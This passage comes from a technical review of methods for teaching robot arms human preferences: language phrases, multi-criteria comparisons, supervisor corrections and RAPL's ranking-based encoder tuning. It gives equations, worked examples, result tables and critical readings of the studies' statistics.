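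To choose which trajectory to show, the algorithm maximises information gain, as in the driving studies, but the possible answers are phrases instead of two choices. It assumes that the teacher has an ideal trajectory in mind and is more likely to use phrases that point more directly from the current trajectory towards it. Suppose the algorithm does not know whether its teacher cares mainly about speed or about distance from the pan. If it shows a slow movement close to the pan, a teacher who cares about speed should say "faster" and one who cares about distance should say "farther away". If it shows a fast movement close to the pan, both would say "farther away", so the answer would not help the algorithm tell them apart.

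### Phrases in simulation and in a kitchen

Hirota and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot arms, one lifting a cube and the other pressing a button. The simulated teacher named a feature at random, but was more likely to name one on which the movement fell further short of the ideal. The reward model learned faster from phrases about randomly chosen trajectories than from comparisons of random pairs, and faster still when the algorithm chose the trajectories.

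These tests favour the method because the simulated teacher's reward used the same hand-written features as the training phrases. To generate those phrases, the researchers labelled pairs of trajectories by speed, height and distance to objects, then used GPT-3.5 to reword the labels. The reward model never receives the list of features, but the list determines which phrases it can interpret.

In the user studies, a real robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without hitting a pan. In the main study, ten people each gave 20 comparisons and 20 phrases, in either order. After every five answers, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with phrases than with comparisons (p < 0.05), although the average for phrases fell between the fifth and tenth phrase. Hirota and colleagues suggest that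 this dip was chance, or that people were more lenient early on.

Giving a phrase took 11.3% less time on average than answering a comparison, even including typing. Nine of the ten participants called phrases time-efficient, and only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and only six said the same of phrases.

Another study with ten people compared chosen trajectories with random ones. Survey scores were 8.3% higher with the chosen ones, but the difference in ratings of the robot's behaviour was not significant. The robot had only 32 recorded trajectories to choose from and showed 20 of them, so many of the same trajectories inevitably appeared in both versions.

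The small collection also limits what the main study shows about reliability. Identifying one favourite among 32 trajectories takes only five bits of information. The robot never trained a new policy on the learned reward, so it could not find behaviour that the reward scored too highly.

### Judging on several criteria

It can be hard to choose which of two attempts is better overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. If teachers choose each attempt half of the time, a reward model learns that the two are about equally good. It does not learn that the first was less hygienic and the second handled the toast less well, even though every teacher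 could have explained this.

In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), the teacher watches two complete attempts side by side, types criteria such as "speed" or "hygiene", and says for each one which attempt was better or whether they were equal. The method discards the ties.

One reward model learns from all of these answers. It is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, with an extra layer that outputs a number. It receives the camera images and the question "What is the score for hygiene?", and a teacher's own wording can replace "hygiene". Its training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the criteria:

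$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau^+_k \mid l_k) - r(\tau^-_k \mid l_k)\big)$$

Here $l_k$ is the name of a criterion, and $\tau^+_k$ and $\tau^-_k$ are the better and worse attempts on it. The same attempt can be $\tau^+$ for handling and $\tau^-$ for hygiene. Because the names are text, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing.

The reward model scores every recorded attempt on each criterion, and FPL rescales the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. FPL keeps these scores separate, where most methods would combine them into a single reward, and trains the policy by imitation. The policy learns to reproduce each attempt's actions given that attempt's scores, which it receives as text, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". To get good behaviour, the operator enters high scores. The robot makes new attempts, teachers judge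 them, and the cycle repeats.

So the teachers never have to decide how much extra time better hygiene justifies, but someone still has to when the robot runs, by choosing the target scores. If no recorded attempt came close to the requested combination of scores, the policy may not be able to achieve it. Torne and colleagues leave the automatic choice of target scores to future work.

### Results on real tasks

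Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four tasks with a real Franka arm, making 20 attempts per method and task. The policy started from π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model already trained to control robots from images and instructions. Two of the rival methods trained the policy in the same way but used a single overall preference per pair of videos. One had as many pairs as FPL, and the other had roughly as many answers, which meant about five times as many pairs on the toast and table tasks.

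| Success rate | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% |

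FPL averages 75%, 38 percentage points above the next best method. The cube task inflates this lead slightly because it tests whether an operator can tell a trained policy which of three bowls to use, and a policy with only an overall score cannot receive that instruction. Without the cube task, FPL averages 73% and the best alternative 40%, a lead of 33 points.

The teachers' freedom to name criteria contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the table and cube tasks, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they did so for the shorts task. On the toast task, people clearly did write their own criteria, using 41 different labels. The policy used five criteria, so someone had to merge the labels or leave some out. If a teacher's unusual concern is left off the final list, the operator cannot ask for it.

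In simulation, FPL also combined qualities that no demonstration had shown together. A robot had to place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs, but its demonstrations included fast placements only on the left peg. Using 100 pairs judged on speed and peg, FPL learned to place the nut on the right peg in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for the better of the two versions trained on overall preferences. The same policy could place the nut on the left peg on request.

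Results from another simulated task suggest that how the policy uses the reward can matter more than the number of criteria. The robot had to put two objects in boxes in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded 84% of the time and the better overall-preference version 79%, a difference well within the uncertainty of three runs. But when the researchers averaged FPL's criteria into a single score and used it to weight the demonstrations for imitation, success fell to 18%.

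### Turning a correction into a preference

A person supervising a robot can also express a preference by taking over. If the supervisor steers the gripper away from a block it is about to knock over, they evidently preferred their own action to the robot's. But nobody sees both actions play out from the same starting point, because the robot cannot return to that point to try the other one.

Direct preference optimisation needs a preferred and a rejected action for the same observation. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by judging actions one at a time. The NeurIPS version, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*, calls the method Action Preference Optimization (APO).

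APO labels the robot's last ten actions before a takeover as undesirable. It labels everything else as desirable, including the supervisor's actions and all the robot's actions that drew no correction. For each action $a$ after an observation $o$, it compares the current policy with the policy as it stood before this round of training:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}, \qquad v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if } a \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if } a \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

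Training maximises $v$. The term $z_0$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one overall, so an action gains only if its probability rises by more than this general drift. Suppose $z_0$ is 0.1 and both weights $\lambda$ are 1. Doubling the probability of a desirable action gives a value of 0.64, compared with 0.48 if the probability is unchanged. Halving the probability of an undesirable action gives 0.69, compared with 0.52 if it is unchanged.

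The weights $\lambda$ account for the size of the policy's errors, which the symbol probabilities don't reflect. The policy here, OpenVLA, writes each movement as a series of symbols, much as a language model writes words, so a symbol that is off by a millimetre counts as wrong in the same way as one that is off by ten centimetres. APO therefore decodes the predicted action and measures its distance from the recorded one. It gives a desirable action more weight if the policy's prediction is still far from it, and an undesirable action more weight if the prediction is still close to it.

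On four simulated tasks with 50 supervised runs each, APO raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Imitating the corrections along with the demonstrations resulted in 39% success. The distance weighting helped on only two tasks, by 12 percentage points on one and 2 on the other.

The gains were larger on a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. After 20 supervised runs, success rose from 65% to 85%, and from 25% to 55% when the researchers moved the stick to new positions. Each condition had 20 test attempts, so one attempt changes the success rate by five percentage points. The 20 supervised runs refined a policy already trained on 100 demonstrations.

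### Recording both actions

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, obtain a true pair from each moment of a takeover. While the supervisor steers, the policy continues to propose actions that the robot does not carry out. The method stores the supervisor's action $a_p$ as preferred and the policy's proposal $a_w$ as rejected. For a new proposal $\tilde a$ in the same state $s$, it adds this term to the policy's loss:

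$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

The term pulls the policy towards the supervisor's action and pushes it away from the rejected one. Suppose the supervisor moves the arm up by 1 cm where the policy would have moved it down by 1 cm. If the policy then proposes 0.5 cm down, the bracket is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and if it proposes 0.5 cm up, the bracket is −1. The bracket reaches its minimum of −2 at 1 cm up and stays there for 2 cm or 3 cm up, so the correction sets a direction more than an exact target.

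The factor $\beta(s)$, which Mo and colleagues call a gate, controls how strongly the correction counts. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward $Q$ of each action. The gate's target is $\sigma(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a))$, where $a_p$ is the supervisor's action and $\tilde a$ is the policy's new proposal. If $Q$ is higher by 2 for the supervisor's action, the target is 0.88. If it is higher by 2 for the policy's proposal, the target is 0.12, so an outdated correction loses most of its influence. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

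OHP-RL's critic depends on a task reward from an image classifier trained to recognise success, so the method uses corrections alongside a reward. When Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning on this reward, success at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 34%. With the gate held constant at 0.5, success was 76%.

They tested OHP-RL on a Franka arm with three tasks, each starting from a few demonstrations. Four of the six methods reached at least 98% success on pressing the bell. On pushing a ball, OHP-RL succeeded 70% of the time without help, compared with 46% for the best rival. On moving a sandbag, it led by only 68% to 66%, though the paper claims a substantial lead.

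The sandbag task provides better evidence that methods can tolerate imprecise corrections if they treat them as pairwise preferences. In one test, supervisors steered the arm only away from danger, not towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while the closest competing method, which partly imitates the corrections, fell from 66% to 30%.

### Who decides when to give feedback

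The algorithm chooses what the teacher sees when it collects comparisons and phrases, but the supervisor decides when to make a correction. An advantage of corrections is that each one concerns something the current policy does. However, the supervisor reacts to visible problems and does not know which correction would teach the robot most.

Supervisors also react late. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlling robots supervised three simulated tasks and tended to step in once the robot's progress had stalled. If a robot grips a block at a bad angle and gets stuck three seconds later, APO's ten-action window may cover only the last half-second. APO would then penalise the actions in that half-second and label the bad grip as desirable. Zhu and colleagues study this delay with a simulated supervisor that intervenes only after the penalty for the robot's errors passes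 a threshold.

The corrections were often no better than what the robot would have done. In *Q-OIL*, the human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. If the two actions are equally likely to be better beforehand, a correction that is right 69.9% of the time provides about 0.12 bits of information about which is better, and one that is right 51.8% of the time provides about 0.001 bits. A takeover contains many such actions, so its total can be higher, but the errors within one takeover are probably related. These figures may also understate what the supervisor conveyed. For example, if the estimate counts only progress on the task, a supervisor who takes a slower route to keep clear of a person gets a lower value.

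APO is more vulnerable to this problem than OHP-RL because it treats all human actions as desirable. OHP-RL's gate can give less weight to a poor correction, but only if the critic assigns it a low value. When a task is new, the critic has been trained on few successes, so its estimates are least reliable during the period when the supervisor intervenes most often.

A missing correction is also ambiguous. APO treats it as approval, but the supervisor may have been distracted. They may also have disliked a harmless movement, such as the way the robot held the chip bag, but not thought it worth grabbing the controls.

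### Cost per answer

The methods count feedback in different units, so their totals are not directly comparable.

| Method | What the person does | Feedback with a real robot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases (Hirota and colleagues) | Watches one movement and types a change | 20 phrases per person | 11.3% less time than a comparison |
| FPL (Torne and colleagues) | Watches two attempts and judges each criterion | 239 to 325 pairs per task | Each judgement 1.85 times as fast as an overall comparison |
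| APO (Xia and colleagues) | Watches every run and takes over when needed | 20 runs per task | Attention throughout each run |
| OHP-RL (Mo and colleagues) | Watches training and takes over when needed | Takeovers throughout training | Attention throughout training, with fewer takeovers over time |

FPL's individual judgements are faster because the teacher watches a pair of videos once and then answers several questions about it, but a whole pair takes longer. If the factor of 1.85 holds for five criteria, judging one pair takes 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. On the toast task, 295 pairs would then take as much time as about 800 overall comparisons. The rival with more pairs used 1,492, roughly twice the human time by this estimate, and succeeded 10% of the time, against FPL's 70%.

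When people give feedback as phrases, answering takes a small part of the total effort. Before any participant typed a phrase, the researchers had collected 321 trajectories of the arm in that kitchen and prepared 496 sentences. The ten participants in the main study gave 200 phrases in total. The preparation is worthwhile if many people use the same robot for similar tasks, but one owner with one unusual task would do better with comparisons.

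The effort of giving corrections depends on how long the supervisor has to pay attention. Someone who takes over for five seconds of a 30-second run still has to watch for all 30 seconds. A takeover may also produce no usable data. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a method that runs the policy at fixed intervals during human control and pairs each prediction with what the robot then did. A takeover that falls between two of these moments yields no pair. Corrections also take skill. Relative to the length of an ideal trajectory, they took more effort than full demonstrations for every participant in *Q-OIL*.

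### When the robot misunderstands

The kitchen study only partly supports the objection that richer answers take more effort, because participants who used phrases did not have to watch two movements or struggle to choose between nearly equal ones. The objection is stronger for corrections, which require constant attention and trained manual skill.

Misinterpretation is a more serious problem. A comparison means much the same to everyone, and if a teacher answers one wrongly, later answers tend to correct the error. But a misunderstood phrase can cause the same error every time. If the robot consistently interprets "give the pan a wide berth" as a request to approach the pan, repeating the phrase makes the reward less accurate. In simulation, the shared space got the direction wrong for 15% to 17% of new examples.

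*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 framework, distinguishes feedback about a feature from feedback about a single behaviour. A remark about distance from a pan, for example, applies to every movement near one. The robot therefore learns more from it than from a single comparison, but if the robot misreads it, the error also does more damage.

The robot also does not learn from a phrase how much farther from the stove the arm should go, because training keeps the vectors for all phrases at about the same length in the shared space. The algorithm assumes that the teacher mentioned the most valuable change. If people instead mention whatever they happened to notice, it wrongly treats the rest as less important. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that their system is limited to objects from its training data and was not built for vague remarks such as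 "Be careful around that stove."

Richer answers make some misunderstandings easier to notice. In another of Hirota and colleagues' studies, the robot showed a changed trajectory after each phrase, for up to ten rounds. A teacher who asks for more distance and sees the arm move closer to the pan knows at once that something went wrong. FPL's separate scores allow a similar check. In one recorded attempt at setting a table, the score for each item changed around when the robot placed it, but the reward learned from overall preferences jumped near the end, when the robot had completed nothing important. A teacher could spot that error by comparing the scores with the video before any policy trained on them.

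## Twenty rankings to realign a manipulation policy that works from camera images

The chip-bag arm from the opening example learned its new grip from 20 rankings. For each one, Tian and colleagues asked a person only to order videos of the arm by preference. Their method, *Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning* (RAPL), uses these rankings to teach the robot which parts of a camera image matter to the person. A fixed formula then scores any behaviour by how closely its video matches a video of behaviour the person likes.

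### Learning what to look at

The driving and coffee-cup studies started from a short list of features, but a camera provides no such list. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, most of which describe the table, the lighting and the robot's arm. Robots therefore usually pass images through an *encoder*, a neural network that condenses each image into a short list of numbers, its *embedding*. Encoders trained on large image collections are easy to obtain, but they weren't trained on what a particular owner wants. An encoder may give nearly the same embedding to images of a bag held by its edge and a bag squeezed in the middle, because both show a robot arm holding a bag.

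In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) call this problem representation misalignment, meaning that what the robot has learned to notice about a task differs from what people care about. They argue that researchers should work on this directly, as well as teaching the task, because people judge the result.

Ordinary preference-based learning has to use the same few answers to learn both which parts of the image matter and what reward to compute from them. RAPL uses the answers only to learn which parts matter.

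### Ranking three videos

The teacher watches three videos and ranks them from best to worst. The best video serves as an anchor, and RAPL takes the ranking to mean that the second-best video resembles the anchor more than the worst one does. Let $d$ be the distance between two videos, as computed from their embeddings. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of the ranking as

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{middle})}}{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{middle})}+e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{worst})}}$$

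Training adjusts the encoder to raise this probability over all the rankings. In effect, it moves good videos closer together and bad ones further away. If the teacher likes grips on both the left and right edges of the bag, the encoder learns that the side doesn't matter.

In the simulations, Tian and colleagues started from ResNet-18, a standard image network, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers. They trained only this layer, which has about 16,000 parameters. The rankings therefore only change how the encoder combines visual patterns that the network already detects.

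Three videos have six possible orders, so ranking them provides up to 2.6 bits of information, while choosing between two videos provides at most one. The teacher also has to watch three videos instead of two.

### Matching the frames of two videos

RAPL measures the distance between two videos by *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each of the $T$ frames in a video gets an equal weight of $1/T$. A transport plan $\mu$ moves all the weight from the frames of one video to the frames of the other, and moving weight costs more between frames that look less alike. The cost $c$ could be the cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The distance between the videos is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

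$$d = \min_{\mu}\ \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c(t,t')\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

Suppose the preferred video has two frames. The gripper approaches the bag in the first and holds it by the edge in the second. The table gives the cost of matching these two frames with three frames from the robot's own videos.

| Robot's frame | Cost to "approaching" | Cost to "holding the edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.1 | 0.9 |
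| Holding the edge | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Squeezing the middle | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the robot approaches and then holds the edge, the optimal plan matches each frame with its counterpart. Each frame has a weight of 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Matching the frames crosswise would give 0.85. If the robot approaches and then squeezes the middle, the distance is 0.40.

With these distances, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of only 56%. If training raises the cost between squeezing the middle and holding the edge from 0.7 to 1.5, the distance to the squeeze video grows to 0.80 and the probability of the correct ranking rises to 66%.

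For real videos with many frames, Tian and colleagues solve a slightly different problem that is much faster to compute. The new objective favors plans that spread the weight over several partners, which makes every match somewhat less precise.

The printed equations contain a sign error. Tian and colleagues define the distance with a minus sign in front of the sum, which would make the two distances −0.15 and −0.40. The ranking formula would then give the correct order a probability of 44%, and training to raise that probability would move the squeeze closer to the edge grip. Reading $c$ as a similarity instead of a cost doesn't fix this, because the minimisation would then match the frames that look least alike. Removing the minus sign makes the equations consistent. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the earlier conference version, has no minus sign there and describes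 the transport in words as having minimal cost.

### A reward for each step

The minus sign belongs in the reward, which is the negative of each frame's share of the cost:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c(t,t')\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

In the example, the good attempt receives −0.05 and −0.10 for its two frames. The squeeze receives −0.05 and −0.35, so the reward also shows that the mistake is in the second frame. An ordinary reward model needs many comparisons to learn which moment of a video the teacher disliked. RAPL gets this from the match with a preferred video, but it can compute the match only after the run ends, because the plan depends on every frame.

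The formula ignores the order of the frames. If the robot's two frames came in reverse order, the optimal plan would match them crosswise and the distance would still be 0.15. Lowering a fork into a bowl and lifting it out can produce the same set of images, so the reward could be nearly the same for both. The reward does depend on how long the robot spends in each position, since every frame carries equal weight.

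The reward also requires at least one preferred video. In the simulations, Tian and colleagues supplied ten expert demonstrations and compared each run with the closest one. The conference version describes the preferred videos as part of the ranked set, in which case they would need no extra work. The ranked set can include preferred videos only if the robot already sometimes behaves as the person wants. Otherwise, someone has to demonstrate the behaviour.

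### From 150 rankings to 25

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL with a simulated teacher on two tasks in a simple two-dimensional world. In one, a robot had to push objects to a goal while keeping them out of a forbidden zone. In the other, it had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. After 150 rankings, policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time on the first task and 60% on the second, similar to policies trained on the true reward. Ordinary reward learning from the same rankings was also fairly competitive on these tasks.

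In the more realistic simulation, a Franka arm had to push two objects together across a table. RAPL reached about 70% success, again close to the result with the true reward, while every other method stayed at or below roughly 10%. In a cluttered version, where the arm had to group the rectangular blocks, leave the cubes alone and ignore the colours, RAPL reached about 65%.

Several of the failed methods used the same optimal-transport reward, but their encoders had not learned from the rankings. One of these encoders was trained on a large collection of everyday first-person video. The transport formula and the ten example videos were therefore not enough by themselves, and the improvement came from tuning the encoder.

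Reducing the number of rankings lowered success gradually at first and then more steeply.

| Rankings | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

Reducing the number of rankings from 150 to 100 lowered the success rate by about 0.1 percentage points per ranking removed, while reducing it from 50 to 25 lowered the rate by about 0.5 points per ranking. With 25 rankings, the robot still learned something useful, but it failed more often than it succeeded.

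Ordinary reward learning improved when it received 300 rankings instead of 150, but Tian and colleagues report that RAPL with 150 still outperformed it "by 75%". This can't mean percentage points, because RAPL's success rate was about 70%. Ordinary reward learning succeeded about 40% of the time if RAPL's rate was 1.75 times as high, or about 18% if the ordinary method's rate was 75% lower. On either reading, RAPL did better with 25 rankings than the ordinary method with 300. But RAPL also had the ten expert demonstrations. A fairer test would have given those to the ordinary reward learner too, for instance by adding rankings that placed them first.

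The researchers also plotted which parts of the image contributed most to each embedding. The encoder trained by ordinary reward learning on 150 rankings responded largely to the arm and the background. With 300 rankings it responded somewhat more to the objects, though still strongly to the arm. RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects, the point of contact and the goal. An encoder that responds to the arm can fit the teacher's rankings if the arm's position happens to differ between the good and bad videos, but this pattern fails once the policy moves the arm somewhere else.

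### From one arm to another

If RAPL's encoder largely ignores the arm, its reward should also work for a different one. Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and used the resulting reward, without further feedback, to train a Kuka arm with a different shape. The Kuka succeeded about as often as with the true reward, while the other methods barely rose above zero. The learned reward was less accurate than before, however. Its rank correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka. (A value of 1 means that the two rewards put every moment of a video in the same order.)

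In the two-dimensional world, a reward learned from a short, stick-shaped robot gave a longer one a success rate of about 80%, compared with 60% for the short one. The longer stick is better at keeping two objects together, and the reward did not penalise it for looking different.

This transfer reduces the feedback needed when someone replaces a robot or owns several. It could be a disadvantage for a person who cares about how the arm moves, for example how close its elbow comes to a shelf.

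Two aspects of these simulations made learning easier than it would be with a person. The policies received the exact positions of the objects, so only the reward depended on images. The researchers also used the true reward to choose a pool of videos in which good, middling and bad behaviour appeared about equally often.

### Realigning a real arm

For the hardware study, Tian and colleagues used a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of arm movements that suits the camera images. For each of three tasks, they trained one on 100 demonstrations that mixed several styles. The end-user's preferences were:

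- picking up a cup by its handle, without touching the inside
- picking up a bag of chips by its edge
- picking up a fork by its handle and placing it gently in a bowl

The researchers then recorded the policy at work and collected 20 rankings per task, which takes about 50 minutes at the rate they report. RAPL tuned the encoder on these rankings and used the resulting reward to label 200 more pairs of behaviours automatically. The policy then learned from these synthetic labels by direct preference optimisation.

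To test each policy, the researchers set up 15 random arrangements of the objects. The policy proposed 100 movements for each arrangement, an algorithm grouped them into four types, and the arm carried out a movement of the most likely type. The end-user graded the result as good or bad. The table gives the share of good results.

| Source of the preference labels | Cup | Fork | Chip bag |
|---|---|---|---|
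| None (initial policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward learning, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward learning, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 labels by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 20 rankings, ordinary reward learning did no better overall than the initial policy. RAPL improved the policy on all three tasks and roughly matched the policy trained on 100 hand-made labels. Both policies produced about 30 good results in 45 test runs, compared with 12 for the initial policy.

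With 15 runs per task, a score of 0.8 means 12 good results, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The improvement on the cup is too large to attribute to chance, but those on the fork and the chip bag are not statistically significant individually. Neither is RAPL's apparent lead over hand labelling on the cup and the bag, which amounts to one or two runs on each.

### Is it five times less data?

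Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL needs a fifth as much human preference data, because 20 rankings did about as well as 100 labels by hand. The comparison is encouraging, but the units differ, since each RAPL ranking covers three videos while direct preference optimisation learns from pairs. If the 100 labels were for pairs, the teacher watched 60 videos for RAPL and 200 for the alternative, a factor of 3.3. In that case, the rankings could carry at most 52 bits of information and the labels at most 100, a factor of about two.

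The study also has only one result for hand labelling, using 100 labels. If 50 would have done as well, the reduction in labels would be a factor of 2.5. If the policy needed more than 100 to reach its best performance, the factor of five might hold only at this level of performance. Repeating the test with 20 and 50 hand labels would have settled this. RAPL's policy also trained on twice as many pairs as the hand-labelled one, and using half as many would have made the comparison closer.

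RAPL saves human judging time but not necessarily robot time. The arm still has to carry out both behaviours in a synthetic pair, because they must start from the same arrangement and RAPL computes their rewards from video. However, one run can be used in several pairs.

The 200 synthetic labels contain no new information about the person, since a computer derives all of them from the 20 rankings and the preferred video. If the encoder confuses two grips, it will mislabel many of the pairs in the same direction.

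The claim may also understate what is possible, because RAPL does not actively select which triplets the teacher ranks. In the simulations, it drew them at random from the pool, and Tian and colleagues mention no selection rule for the real arm. Random triplets can waste much of the teacher's effort. If the cup videos showed the right grasp only 20% of the time, as in the test of the initial policy, about half of all random triplets would contain no right grasp. RAPL would then use the least bad of three wrong grasps as its anchor. In the conference version, Tian and colleagues recommend active selection as a next step, along with making the method robust to noisy answers.

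### Copying labels to similar clips

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses transport differently, to copy labels from ten labelled pairs to thousands of unlabelled ones. Its method, VOTP, takes an encoder from a video model trained on a huge collection of human activity and does not tune it. VOTP treats each clip as a single point and computes one transport plan between all the labelled clips and a set of unlabelled clips.

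Suppose the teacher preferred clip G to clip B, and clips X and Y have no label. The plan moves a weight of 0.4 from G to X and from B to Y, and 0.1 from G to Y and from B to X. The evidence that X is better than Y is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence that Y is better is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15, which becomes a score of 0.6 in favour of X when rescaled so that the maximum is 1. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the labelled pairs, discards unlabelled pairs with a score close to zero, and trains an ordinary reward model on the remaining pairs.

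VOTP worked well with an untuned encoder, whereas untuned encoders failed in RAPL's simulations. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. VOTP's tests reward walking, hopping and completing manipulations, and good and bad attempts at these look quite different. RAPL's tests depend on how the robot completes a task, for example whether it pushes two objects together or separately. VOTP also encodes whole clips, so it can use the order of the frames.

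### How accurate do automatic labels have to be?

RAPL and VOTP both train on labels that no person has checked. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, measured how much the accuracy of such labels matters. Their labels name a style, such as grasping an object low or high, instead of ranking behaviours. The user later asks for the style they want.

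Their method, SPT, trains one model on labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks. The model learns to act in a requested style and to recognise the style in a recording by answering questions such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high. For a new task, the researchers provide 100 demonstrations without style labels. A frozen copy of the model labels them, and the policy then trains on the labelled demonstrations.

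In simulation, with five pairs of styles, the automatic labels were 96.4% accurate. The trained policy followed the requested style in 83.8% of runs in the results table (84.8% in the abstract). A policy that learned the new task without style labels did so in 59.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both completed the task itself in nearly 90% of runs. On a real arm, SPT followed the requested style in 37 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 without the labels. One of the two real-arm transfers was from air hockey to billiards, with direct and bank shots as the styles.

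Hong and colleagues then varied only the labels. With shuffled labels, the policy followed the requested style about half the time, so it had lost nearly all the control it had learned on earlier tasks. For placing an object in the centre or corner of a tray, the automatic labels were 90% accurate, and the policy followed the request 83% of the time, compared with 98% with correct labels. The wrong labels may have lowered the rate by up to 15 percentage points. Some of this gap could be chance, because the automatic labels for grasp height were all correct, and the two versions still scored 90% and 96% on identical data.

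Tian and colleagues don't report what share of their 200 synthetic labels a person would agree with. The teacher could estimate this by judging only a few dozen of the pairs, and the figure would help to explain why performance improved less with the fork than with the cup.

SPT needs no style labels for a new task, but in simulation it used 1,600 labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks for each pair of styles. Labelling a new task's demonstrations by hand would take 100 labels, so unless the earlier labels already exist, SPT saves labelling only after about 16 new tasks. With just ten correctly labelled demonstrations, the policy followed the request 75% of the time for placement and 86% for grasp height. SPT also requires that the style the user wants be in its fixed vocabulary and appear in the new demonstrations.

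### Demonstrations in place of rankings

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* adapts cloth-handling diffusion policies with demonstrations of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Two real arms had to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three different ways. The paper's method, RKO, treats each demonstration separately as good or bad, much as APO does with single actions. It gives extra weight to demonstrations that resemble one from the other group, because these show most clearly where wanted and unwanted folds differ.

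Each policy made ten attempts at each of the nine tasks and earned partial credit for correct steps. On average, RKO scored 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.56 for a policy that only imitated the wanted demonstrations. RKO did better on all nine tasks, though scores varied widely between attempts. Direct preference optimisation averaged 0.55, no better than imitation. This may be because its derivation assumes that the preferred and rejected actions follow the same observation, which is true of RAPL's synthetic pairs but not of separately recorded folding demonstrations.

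RKO needed a fair amount of data to work well. With only 20 desired demonstrations of one way to fold trousers, it did worse than all the other methods, and the arms often ended up in positions the training data didn't cover.

| Method | Preference feedback | Who gave it | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL on a real arm | 20 rankings of three videos per task | A person | 100 demonstrations per task and a preferred video |
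| VOTP | 10 labelled pairs per dataset | A program, in the main tests | 10,000 to 50,000 pairs in total and a pretrained video model |
| SPT in simulation | 1,600 labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks per pair of styles | A program | 100 unlabelled demonstrations of the new task |
| RKO on real cloth | 60 wanted and 60 unwanted demonstrations per way of folding | People steering the arms | 100 demonstrations of a third way of folding |

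A demonstration of folding trousers lasts 24 seconds on average, so 60 of them take 24 minutes of skilled steering, not counting resets. The demonstrations of unwanted behaviour can be recordings made for another purpose. RAPL is less work for the teacher, who only has to watch and rank, but its policy has to produce the wanted behaviour at least occasionally. Demonstrations are therefore more practical for an owner who wants a fold that the robot has never made.

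### New rooms and new tasks

RAPL's hardware tests moved the objects around but kept the same cup, fork and bag. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark built to test whether learned preferences also hold in other settings. It contains 312 tasks and 40,800 generated demonstrations. Preferences are stated in words, such as "avoid certain object" or picking up a mug by its handle. The benchmark scores task success separately from preference satisfaction, which it rates as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 and counts only if the robot completes the task.

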